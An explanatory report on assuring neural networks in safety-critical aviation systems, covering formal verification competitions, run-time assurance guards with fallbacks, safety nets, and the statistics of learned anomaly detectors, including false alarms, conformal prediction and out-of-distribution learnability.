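VNN-COMP is the annual competition for these tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 competition had 3,618 problems, on networks ranging from about 100 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 138 million. α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier, won in both 2025 and 2026. The table gives its results on some of the 2025 problem sets.

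| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Remaining life of a mechanical part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 100% |
| Image classifier, VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 100% |
| Image classifier, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% |
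| Image classifier, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but the transformers' internal operations are harder to bound tightly than ReLUs. The percentages also depend on how the designers chose the problems. For the last three rows, they removed problems that a simple method could already prove, so the remaining problems are fairly hard and the percentages would be higher on a random sample.

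The size of $X$ matters most for safety. For the image classifiers, $X$ is a tiny box around one photograph. In the vision transformer problems, each pixel value may change by at most 1/255 of its range, and a proof shows that no such change alters the network's answer for that photograph. Proving this for 200 photographs gives no guarantee for any other. The control-system certificates are closer to what a safety engineer wants, because $X$ is every state within stated limits. Those networks have at most six inputs and a few thousand parameters. A detector that reads a few voltages and currents could be that small, but raw camera images have too many pixels.

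Verifiers can have bugs, and some have reported proofs that are probably wrong. One set of problems in the 2025 competition consists entirely of false properties with well-hidden counterexamples, so any "proof" reported there is probably a mistake. On these problems, NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 proofs, and CORA, which came fourth, reported 18. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a report that none exists has to be taken on trust unless it comes with a checkable proof. The organisers' long-term aim is for verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check, and a regulator would be wise to ask for the same.

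### The bearing-life project

EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, for use by maintenance staff on the ground. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises their April 2023 report. The partners checked whether the network behaved as intended and whether it was stable and robust, meaning that modest changes in its input didn't change the estimate too much. They concluded that formal methods can supply evidence for several of the objectives in EASA's Concept Paper, but that the tools need further development before they can handle models with many inputs.

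Collins also contributed three networks of this kind to VNN-COMP, with properties of three types:

- Robustness: between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%, and the estimate must stay within a set range.
- Monotonicity: an input shifts by 5% to 20% in one direction, and the estimate must move the right way. For example, a stronger sign of wear shouldn't lengthen the predicted life.
- If-then rules: when the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate must lie in a given range.

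In the 2025 competition, six of the seven verifiers solved all 62 problems. Each of the six reported that the networks satisfied 39 of the properties and violated 23.

The failure rate of more than a third doesn't measure how good the networks are, because a script generates the robustness and monotonicity problems around randomly chosen test points. A change of 40% in 16 readings may be far outside anything a working sensor would produce. Engineers can still respond to each counterexample by retraining the network, narrowing the range of inputs it may receive, or concluding that the property was too strict. Cofer (2023), presenting the project's ideas for Collins, compares inputs near the edge of the ODD with the abnormal inputs that DO-178C testers already try. A verifier extends this kind of test to every input inside the box.

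The choice of application also reflects the limits of current work. A wrong estimate of bearing life usually leads to an early or late repair, and people and inspections come between the estimate and the repair. Nobody has published a comparable exercise for a network that switches aircraft power.

### Does the property capture safety?

*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) discusses a scheme that treats a system as acceptable if it does what it is supposed to do, its developers have properly captured what that is, and it causes no unacceptable harm. Formal verification addresses the first condition, and only for the parts of the intended behaviour that someone has written as formulas.

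A verifier would immediately expose the generator detector's mistake about the dead generator, but only if the developers had specified how it should treat generators with no voltage, which they didn't think to do. Specifying the right property is even harder for perception, because no formula over pixel values defines a No Entry sign, and if one existed, it could replace the network. Engineers therefore prove robustness around labelled pictures instead. This is useful, but it doesn't prove that the network recognises signs correctly, since a network that calls every picture a No Entry sign is also perfectly robust.

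A property of the network's output may also be the wrong thing to prove, because the harm happens in the physical system. Sasaki et al. (2026) report on a category of ARCH-COMP, a related competition, in which tools analyse the network together with the system it controls. For ACAS Xu, this would mean proving that the drone and the intruder stay apart over a whole encounter. Such a proof has to bound the physical motion as well as the network's outputs, and the uncertainty at each step carries into the next. It also needs a mathematical model of the aircraft, and that model may be wrong.

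### Does $X$ cover reality?

The proof about the detector is correct, but it covers only ripple between 0.2 and 0.4. A generator that has lost 80% of its voltage and ripples at 0.1 lies just outside the box. There, $h_1$ is 0.7 and $h_2$ is 0.5, so $y$ is −0.3 and the detector reports the generator as healthy. Trying to verify a larger box would have exposed this error, so engineers should make $X$ as large as the ODD and treat every failed proof near its edges as information about the detector.

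A larger box also has a drawback, because it contains more combinations of inputs that never occur. A counterexample at one of these combinations is harmless, but someone has to show that the combination never occurs. No box covers an influence that isn't an input to the network, such as contactor wear. If wear distorts the readings, they may still lie within $X$, where the proof holds, but they no longer describe the generator accurately.

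Rueß and Burton argue that the problem is more fundamental, because engineers turn to AI mainly where they can't know the full details of the operating context in advance, while safety standards assume that they do. This is true of a car in city traffic, but less true of an aircraft's electrical network, where engineers chose every component and know the physical limits of most of the signals. Verification is more useful in such closed settings, which are more common in industry than one might think from the literature on self-driving cars.

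### Does the deployed network match the verified one?

A proof about a neural network usually assumes exact arithmetic, but an aircraft computer rounds. A machine that keeps three significant digits computes $(4 + 1000) - 1000$ as 0, because 1004 rounds to 1000, but computes $4 + (1000 - 1000)$ as 4. Real processors keep more digits but still round, so the order of the additions can change a network's output.

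In the 2025 competition, a verifier called NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 problems on CIFAR-100 pictures and took first place. The organisers accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property, with no tolerance, when they ran the network on their own computers. When they allowed a discrepancy of one millionth, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong answers and it dropped to last place. For large networks, NNV can use a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the mistakes. The organisers also found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They tightened the rules in 2026, but Ladner and colleagues accept that no rule can make the verdict in such borderline cases independent of the machine.

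Aviation needs an answer to this, because EASA and the draft ED-324 both require that the installed model keep the properties of the trained one. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose a way to show it. The researchers, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, give the implementation an error budget. Let $t$ be the right answer, $f_1$ the trained model and $f_2$ the model on the aircraft. For the worst error over a set of test inputs $x_i$,

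$$\max_i |t(x_i) - f_2(x_i)| \;\le\; \max_i |t(x_i) - f_1(x_i)| + \max_i |f_1(x_i) - f_2(x_i)|$$

If the requirement allows an error of 0.05 and the trained model's worst error is 0.04, the installed version can differ from the trained one by up to 0.01 and still meet the requirement. Valot and colleagues derive similar limits for other common measures, including average error and classification accuracy.

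They also define four levels of detail for describing the model. The lowest gives only the mathematics. The next fixes the number format, including what happens when a result doesn't fit, such as 128 in an 8-bit integer whose maximum is 127. The third fixes the order of every elementary operation, and the highest specifies how the operations use the processor, so that both versions give identical results down to the last bit. More detail leaves less room for discrepancy but takes more work and ties the model to particular hardware. In several industrial cases, the installed models kept the required properties even with reduced precision, so exact copying may often be unnecessary.

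The same idea can extend a formal proof to the version installed on the aircraft. The detector's output is at least 0.2 throughout the verified box and the threshold is 0.1, so the property still holds if the installed version's output differs by less than 0.1. But Valot and colleagues measure the difference on test inputs, whereas the proof covers every input in $X$. For the proof to still cover all of $X$, the developers would need to prove a limit on the difference for every input in it. Some verifiers already account for rounding on ordinary processors, which provides part of that limit.

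### Cheaper proofs

Formally verifying a single conventional program used to take experts years, but AI has recently made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its language model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

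Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains why language models suit writing proofs despite their errors. A small, trusted program called a proof checker inspects every step and rejects an invalid proof, so the model can try again. This is a strong answer to the usual worry about using unreliable AI in safety work. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the proofs in Anthropic's project at a billion lines. No person could review that much, but a sound checker makes human review of the proofs unnecessary.

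People still have to review what is being proved. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover programs that start from 239 chosen entry points with inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled processor and operating system. They show that these programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A library that passes could still return the wrong answer. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, observe that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to the specification and the model of the world behind it. They work for a company that sells verification, but the libraries support their point. "Doesn't crash" is unusually easy to specify because it means the same thing for every program and requires no domain expert.

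AI could help assure learned components by proving that the code running a network never overflows or misses its deadline, that an installed model stays within its error budget, or that the conventional logic around the network follows its specification. AI can also help build verification tools. According to Ladner and colleagues, two researchers used the coding assistant Claude Code to create vibecheck, the verifier that came second in VNN-COMP 2026, in two months. That result is impressive, but a verifier written this way is a further reason to require proofs that an independent checker can inspect.

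None of this supplies the missing definition of a failing generator. A language model could suggest properties, and its list would probably have included the dead generator, but engineers would still have to judge whether the list was complete. The airliner's switching component is easier to specify, because its most important rule is that it must never command the tie closed while the failed generator's contactor is closed. A verifier could try to prove this for every combination of measurements in the ODD. The proof would concern the contactor's measured position, so a false reading from a bad contact like the one in the A319 could still cause the component to break the rule. Engineers may not need to prove such a short rule about the network, because a few lines of conventional code beside it could enforce the rule directly.

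## Can a simpler system guard a learned one?

In run-time assurance, a trusted monitor watches an untrusted component and switches to a safe fallback when necessary. Conventional code that enforces a safety rule beside a neural network is a small example. The approach works when engineers can define what counts as dangerous, measure it without relying on the learned component, and provide a safe fallback. Many control functions meet these conditions, but perception often doesn't, and some systems have no safe fallback.

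### Monitor, switch and fallback

The airliner's load manager shows how the parts work together (its numbers are still illustrative). Several times a second:

1. The learned load manager proposes which loads to supply.
2. A monitor, written as ordinary software, predicts the state of the generator if the proposal goes ahead.
3. If that state is safe, a switch passes the proposal on unchanged.
4. If it isn't, the switch connects the fallback, a fixed rule that drops everything except the 25 kW of essential loads.

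Control engineers proposed this design in 1998 under the name Simplex architecture. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as

$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if the predicted next state is in } C_S \\ u_{\text{b}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $u_{\text{des}}$ is the command from the untrusted component, $u_{\text{b}}$ is the command from the fallback, and $C_S$ is the set of safe states.

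This rule does not depend on how the untrusted component works. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that verifying safety therefore gets no harder when the component becomes more complex, and that engineers can change the component without repeating the verification. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the component itself, and regard the guard as an addition to it.

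ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) turns the idea into an industry standard. ASTM, an American standards organisation, wrote it with drones in mind but expects that it may also suit parts of crewed aircraft. Under the standard, a manufacturer could use run-time assurance instead of the usual evidence from design and development, for example for a neural network or a car part whose source code is unavailable.

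*ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, 2021), a paper by members of the working group, describes a draft of the standard. The draft requires the monitor, switch and fallback to have the same assurance level as the function they protect, so a level A function needs a level A guard. Another trusted part, the input manager, checks incoming data before the guard uses them. The most demanding rule is that wherever the learned component operates, a monitor must be able to detect its misbehaviour and a fallback must be able to keep the system safe. Where either is missing, the designers must build one or forbid operation there. This can shrink the component's operational design domain, perhaps by a lot.

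### When the guard has to act

A system can be within all its limits and already be lost. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no brakes can stop it in time. With a maximum deceleration $a$, a car at distance $d$ from the wall can still stop only if its speed $v$ satisfies

$$v^2 \le 2ad$$

The recoverable states are those that satisfy this condition, and they form the set $C_S$ when the fallback is full braking. The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the car is still in this set, because the fallback by definition fails outside it.

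The same applies to electrical loads. Suppose the airliner's remaining generator can carry 130 kW for 5 seconds before its protection trips, and the fallback takes 1 second to shed the excess. During the last of those 5 seconds, the generator is still running, but the fallback can no longer shed the excess in time. If the monitor checks every half-second, it must switch to the fallback as soon as it finds less than 1.5 seconds remaining, because less than 1 second may remain at the next check.

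Finding the recoverable set is the hard part for a complicated system. Engineers can calculate it in advance, which makes the check in service quick, but the methods often find only a small part of the true set. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the present state and check whether the system ends up somewhere safe, such as a holding circle for an aeroplane. This works better for complex systems, but the prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead it goes.

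A set that is too small is safe, but it makes the monitor repeatedly take control from a component that was doing nothing dangerous. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to reduce these unnecessary interventions for a wheeled robot that follows a path. Before the robot runs, they calculate how far it can stray from the path, in position and heading, and still recover under a conventional controller, for each of many ranges of conditions. The monitor then assembles the set that fits the current conditions, and can also choose between several fallback controllers.

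They tested the design in simulation and on a physical robot, where it guarded a controller trained to imitate demonstrated driving. The robot stayed safe even when they injected faults. The monitor's check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands. This is good evidence that a guard can be fast and fairly permissive. However, the robot's error has only two dimensions, and such calculations get much harder with more dimensions.

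### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Switching to a fallback can be a drastic response to a small mistake. Suppose the load manager allocates 104 kW to the 100 kW generator. The fallback would cut the supply to 25 kW, although a cut of 4 kW would have been enough. A safety filter makes the smallest change that keeps the system recoverable:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u}\, \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert \quad \text{such that the next state stays in } C_S$$

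When the command is already safe, the filter leaves it alone.

The filter must solve this problem in every control cycle. Jäger and colleagues warn that for many nonlinear systems a solution in time is hard to guarantee, and that conflicting constraints can leave no solution. They also attribute chattering, or rapid switching back and forth near the edge of the safe set, to filters. Hobbs and colleagues attribute it mainly to Simplex switches and count smoothness as an advantage of filters. Both can be right, because a filter's correction may be smooth in theory but still chatter when noisy measurements repeatedly cross the boundary. A switch can avoid chattering by latching, or staying with the fallback until a separate release condition holds.

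A third option is to blend the two commands, giving the fallback more weight as the system gets closer to danger. Blending is hard to verify because a blend of two safe commands can be unsafe. If the learned controller steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, averaging their commands can send the vehicle straight into it. Neither blending nor small corrections would work for the airliner's contactors, which are either open or closed. A guard there can only allow a command, block it or issue a different one.

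### How much a guard reduces the risk

Suppose the learned switching component issues an unsafe command once in 10,000 flight hours, and the guard misses one in 1,000 of these. If the misses have nothing to do with what caused the commands, the hazard rate is

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-7}$$

per flight hour, or one in 10 million hours, which is 100 times too high for a catastrophic failure. To reach one in a billion, the guard could miss only one unsafe command in 100,000.

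Tests could support each of these figures separately. By the $3/p$ rule, the claim about the component requires 30,000 failure-free hours, or about 12 days on 100 test rigs. The claim about the improved guard requires 300,000 simulated unsafe commands without a miss, or three and a half days at one per second. Testing the whole system to the same standard would take 3 billion hours. Testing the two parts separately takes far less time, but it supports the claim about the whole system only if multiplying the two figures is valid.

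A shared sensor can make it invalid, because the false reading that causes the unsafe command can also make it look safe to the guard. Let $c$ be the share of unsafe commands with a cause that also defeats the guard, and let $m$ be the share of the others that the guard misses. The hazard rate becomes

$$10^{-4} \times \left[\,c + (1-c)\,m\,\right]$$

| Share of unsafe commands with a common cause | Hazard rate if the guard misses 1 in 1,000 of the others | Hazard rate if it misses none of the others |
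|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 million hours | Zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5 million hours | 1 in 10 million hours |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 910,000 hours | 1 in 1 million hours |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 99,000 hours | 1 in 100,000 hours |

If one unsafe command in 100 has a cause that also makes the guard fail, unsafe commands get past the guard at about 1,100 times the catastrophic limit, and improving the guard's logic hardly helps. Meeting the limit would require fewer than one unsafe command in 100,000 to have such a cause. Service experience can't confirm that, because there would be only about 9,000 unsafe commands in the 90 million hours a fleet flies in its lifetime.

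A shared blind spot has the same effect even when nothing is broken. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe guards for self-driving cars that check planned movements against the same computed picture of the road that the planner uses. If a pedestrian is missing from the picture, neither the planner nor the guard reacts to her. An Uber test car that hit a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had first detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but its software kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to unidentified object to bicycle, and so never correctly predicted her path. A guard using that picture would probably have approved the car's path. Separate sensors and separately trained networks help, but as with separately written programs, Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to show that they fail independently.

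Very simple guards can be defended better, because a few lines of code, unlike a learned component, may have no faults at all. Suppose an assessor is 99.9% sure that the guard's logic is perfect, and the remaining doubt doesn't depend on how often the learned component errs. If that component errs $10^{-4}$ times per hour, the risk from faulty logic is at most $10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-7}$ per hour, even if the same situations are difficult for both. Bloomfield and Rushby accept very strong claims for systems with such "possibly perfect" guards. But the argument doesn't cover false sensor readings.

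### A guard with one manoeuvre

The best flight evidence comes from a system that overrides human pilots, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which US Air Force F-16 fighters have carried since autumn 2014. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the path meets the buffer, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

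In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor called three times for a recovery, and Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their aims, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system therefore stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, and when equipment it depends on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

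To avoid false pull-ups, the designers had to know how late pilots were willing to start a recovery. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers concluded that a recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground. The guard therefore acts very close to the edge of the recoverable set, which is possible because it has only one manoeuvre to predict.

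Hobbs and colleagues give the system's reliability as 98%. If that means it fails in 2 of every 100 cases where a pilot needs it, it is far too unreliable to be an airliner's only protection. It would still prevent most of the crashes that would happen without it, because it acts only after the pilot has failed to. It also has advantages that a guard for a learned component may lack. The ground doesn't move, a map shows where it is, and pulling up is nearly always the right response.

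### Learned taxiing and flight control

There is less evidence for guards over learned components. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2023) examines a drone that taxis along the centreline of a runway. A neural network estimates the drone's position and heading from a wing-mounted camera, and a simple conventional controller steers. The researchers tested two such networks in a flight simulator, with runs of about three minutes, to map the conditions in which each did well.

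In simulations of dirt on the lens, the network that was better overall failed for certain positions of the dirt, while the other was less sensitive to it. The monitor uses such results to choose between the networks, and if neither is good enough, it switches to a conventional fallback. To prevent rapid switching, a rule can require, for example, that the image has been poor for 10 seconds and the other network has been inactive for 20 seconds before the monitor switches.

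He and Schumann treat the monitor's choice as assurance that the selected network is safe. This claim is too strong, because the map comes from a sample of simulated runs and leaves out any condition that nobody simulated. They also give no figures for how often the monitor stopped the drone from leaving the runway, and they didn't test it on a real drone.

Learned flight controllers have flown, but usually with a person as the fallback. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft, flown over two decades, on which a neural network learns the differences between the real aircraft and its designers' model. A safety pilot takes over if the network behaves badly. This arrangement is sensible for a test programme, but it gives regulators little evidence about an automatic guard, because a pilot can recognise problems that nobody programmed a monitor to detect.

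### Safety nets

A safety net guards a neural network using a list of the network's mistakes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes two safety nets that the team built at the German Aerospace Center for simplified horizontal and vertical collision-avoidance systems inspired by ACAS X. Each system has a table that gives the correct advisory for every point on a grid of situations.

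The researchers trained small networks on the entire table and held nothing back for testing, since the aim was to memorise it. They then ran the networks on every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong. In use, the software checks this list first and runs the network only if the situation isn't listed. The combination therefore matches the table at every grid point however inaccurate the network is, although a less accurate network needs a longer list.

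| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Advisories the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the list | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB or more that ACAS X needs as a table, and conclude that both safety nets would fit on current aircraft computers. The comparison overstates the saving, because the simplified systems have much smaller tables. One byte can record the advisory at each grid point, so a plain array would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the safety nets need. More compact storage would reduce the vertical safety net to an estimated 20 MiB. Compression would matter more for the full ACAS Xu, which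 has around 1.2 billion grid points in each part of the table, but nobody yet knows how long the list of mistakes would be.

The guarantee also covers only the grid points. Between them, the software rounds to the nearest point, whereas the original system interpolates. Work on an earlier safety net for ACAS Xu proved agreement over continuous ranges of inputs, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach.

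Even so, this is one of the few designs that removes all of a network's errors relative to its specification, which is possible because the specification is a finite table. The airliner's detector has no such table, and if engineers had one covering every state of a generator, they would have little need for the detector.

### Assuring the component or the system

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that much research wrongly focuses on making the network itself safe. In their view, this restricts what the network can do, and the proof of its safety may never be good enough. They would rather design the system so that its safety doesn't depend on the network. IEC 61508's advice against AI in most safety functions is consistent with this approach.

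Their preferred case is a plant that already has an independent safety function, such as an automatic shutdown. Engineers add a learned controller alongside the old controller, and a monitor chooses between them in every control cycle. If the learned controller misbehaves, the monitor returns control to the old one, usually before a shutdown is necessary. The learned controller's mistakes then lead to lost production time, and it can keep learning in service. The engineers must still show that the learned controller and the monitor can't interfere with the shutdown.

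Without an independent safety function, the argument is harder to make, and Winther and Fredriksen require evidence that the monitor will hand over control before the system becomes unsafe, that the old controller can recover from that point, and that neither the network nor the monitor can make the old controller fail. They accept that this depends on how fast the process changes. A tank that takes ten minutes to overfill leaves plenty of time, unlike a generator fault with a 20-millisecond deadline.

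Bloomfield and Rushby also want to trust the learned part as little as possible, but they are more pessimistic about guards. An automatic emergency brake is simple enough to assure, but it mainly prevents forward collisions, and one study sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories. A guard that recognises more dangers needs learned perception, and then nobody can assure the guard. They suggest layers, as in nuclear plants, where a limitation system acts before the emergency shutdown. In a car, a second learned system could prevent most dangerous situations, so that the emergency brake rarely has to act.

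Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, doubt that guards reduce the assurance burden as much as their supporters hope. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs is often a learned component itself. If a system has several monitors and fallbacks, the logic that chooses between them can be as hard to assure as the original function. The usual pairing of a level A guard with a level C component is allowed only if the guard detects every failure of the component in all operating conditions. ASTM's standard is less strict and allows the guarded function to be wholly unassured. The aerospace research group AVSI has left open whether Simplex monitors can work for every application of machine learning.

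A guard can also remove the benefit that justified the learned component. Winther and Fredriksen admit that an output monitor rejects any command it can't recognise as safe, even one that is better than the conventional command. A self-driving car may have to avoid a safe and efficient manoeuvre because it would trigger the emergency brake. This matters most when the benefit lies near the boundary of the safe set, since the guard rarely interferes well inside it.

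The airliner's load manager is such a case. A guard that caps the total at 100 kW and protects the essential 25 kW still lets the manager choose among all the other loads, so assuring the system as a whole is clearly the better approach. For the detector, an overcurrent relay can catch gross faults, but only another detector could catch the subtle ones, so most of the evidence must be about the detector itself.

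The switching component is harder to guard than it looks, even though the rule is simple. Conventional code can block any command to close the tie while the failed generator is connected, but blocking isn't always safe. A conventional lockout of this kind cut off the A319's essential busbar. The airliner would need a fallback that restores power within 100 milliseconds and a separate way to confirm that the contactor is open, such as a position switch that doesn't share the current sensor's wiring.

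## When can a learned anomaly detector be relied on?

Engineers can rely on a learned anomaly detector to flag faults that show up clearly in its sensor readings, provided that someone checks its alarms and there is other protection against the faults it misses. They have much less reason to treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that the system is healthy, because a fault may leave no trace the detector can recognise.

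### From score to alarm

A detector raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold. The score may be a reconstruction error, as in the satellite autoencoder, or an estimated probability that something is wrong. Some healthy systems score higher than some faulty ones, so any threshold produces errors. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more missed faults.

Suppose that a generator on the airliner fails once in 100,000 flight hours. The detector makes one decision a second, catches 99% of the failures, and wrongly reports a fault in one healthy decision in a million. (These numbers are illustrative.) Each hour it produces on average

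$$3600 \times 10^{-6} = 0.0036$$

false alarms, or 3.6 per 1,000 hours, and

$$10^{-5} \times 0.99 = 9.9 \times 10^{-6}$$

real ones. Only about one alarm in 365 is real. The illustrative fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have 10,800 false alarms a year and about 30 real ones, and its crews would soon learn to expect a false one.

This detector does extremely well on a measure researchers often report, the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the scores of healthy and failing generators follow bell curves of equal width, the two error rates above require the centres of the curves to be about seven standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of about 0.9999997. But the AUC doesn't depend on how rare faults are, so it can't show whether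 a detector's alarms are worth acting on.

For half of the detector's alarms to be real, the designers would have to raise the threshold until it gave only one false alarm in about 400 million decisions on a healthy system. With the same bell curves, it would then miss 11% of failures instead of 1%.

### Waiting, or asking a second sensor

A simpler remedy is persistence, raising the alarm only after several suspicious decisions in a row. Whatever caused the first error is often still there a second later, so false alarms can still get through, although three errors in a row would almost never happen if errors were independent. If each false alarm has an even chance of lasting through each further decision, a quarter of them last through two more, and one alarm in 92 is real.

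The designers could instead require a second source, such as a temperature sensor in the generator, to agree. For the table, we assume that this sensor also catches 99% of failures and wrongly confirms a false alarm one time in 1,000, independently of the detector.

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms per 1,000 hours | Share of alarms that are real | Failures missed | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
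| One suspicious decision | 3.6 | 1 in 365 | 1% | None |
| Three in a row | 0.9 | 1 in 92 | About 1% | 2 seconds |
| Second source agrees | 0.0036 | Nearly 3 in 4 | About 2% | None, if both respond at once |

The second source helps far more, but it doubles the number of missed failures, because a failure is now missed if either source misses it. A shared cause, such as a dip in a common power supply, would undo much of the benefit, as it would with a run-time guard.

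A two-second delay doesn't matter for a bearing that wears out over weeks, but it rules out persistence for a short circuit that the controller must disconnect within 20 milliseconds. A detector that decided every millisecond could fit three decisions into that time, but it would make 1,000 times as many decisions, and successive readings would share much of their noise. These problems are a good reason to leave fast faults to a conventional relay and use the learned detector for slow ones.

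### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a way to set the threshold with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. The developers collect scores from $n$ healthy cases that they didn't use in training, and set the threshold at the $k$-th highest. If a new healthy case comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores. The probability that it exceeds the threshold is therefore at most

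$$\frac{k}{n+1}$$

With 9,999 healthy cases and $k = 10$, the limit is one in 1,000. The result holds for any network, however badly trained, and for any distribution of scores. A limit of one in a million requires at least 999,999 healthy cases.

It assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probabilities. Successive readings from one flight aren't exchangeable with readings from another. The same is true of readings from a worn but healthy generator if all the calibration data came from new ones. The worn generator's anomaly scores may drift upwards for years, causing more false alarms.

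The limit is also an average over all decisions. If engine starts make up 1% of a detector's decisions, it could give a false alarm in one of every ten decisions during engine start and none in cruise, and still stay within a limit of one per 1,000. Developers can calibrate the detector separately for each phase of flight, but then each phase needs its own data.

The guarantee does not cover missed faults, because it is calculated without any fault data. A detector that outputs random numbers regardless of its sensor readings would satisfy it. If that detector is set to a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, it also catches only one fault in 1,000. Evidence that a detector catches faults therefore has to come from data that includes faults.

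### Faults that nobody has recorded

Developers often have few or no recorded faults, so they train on normal data and hope that the detector will flag anything unfamiliar. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend their 2022 work on when this can succeed. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on data from known classes, can get as close as desired to the best available detector given enough data, for every kind of unfamiliar data in a stated family.

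They prove that no algorithm achieves this when the family is unrestricted, because normal and unfamiliar data may overlap. In the airliner, a healthy generator's voltage sags smoothly when a large pump starts. Failing generators might never produce such a sag in one fleet, but produce most of the sags that occur in another. The best detector ignores the sag in the first fleet and raises an alarm in the second. But the normal recordings from the two fleets are identical, so any algorithm trained on them builds the same detector for both, and that detector must be wrong in one.

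Even without overlap, detection isn't always learnable. Fang and colleagues show that, for ordinary fully connected networks, it is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital sensors satisfy this condition, since a 12-bit sensor has 4,096 possible readings. But ten of them have about $10^{36}$ combinations, so a guarantee that holds once the data have covered the normal combinations is of little practical use. The positive results are for more favourable cases, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from the training images in content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one method to work everywhere.

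Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find this theory too pessimistic because such detectors work reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of data suffices for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount can vary with the case. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform definition. This is a fair defence of the methods, but it helps an assessor less than a developer, because the assessor has to know whether the data collected so far are enough. Under the weaker definition, that may depend on facts that are not known.

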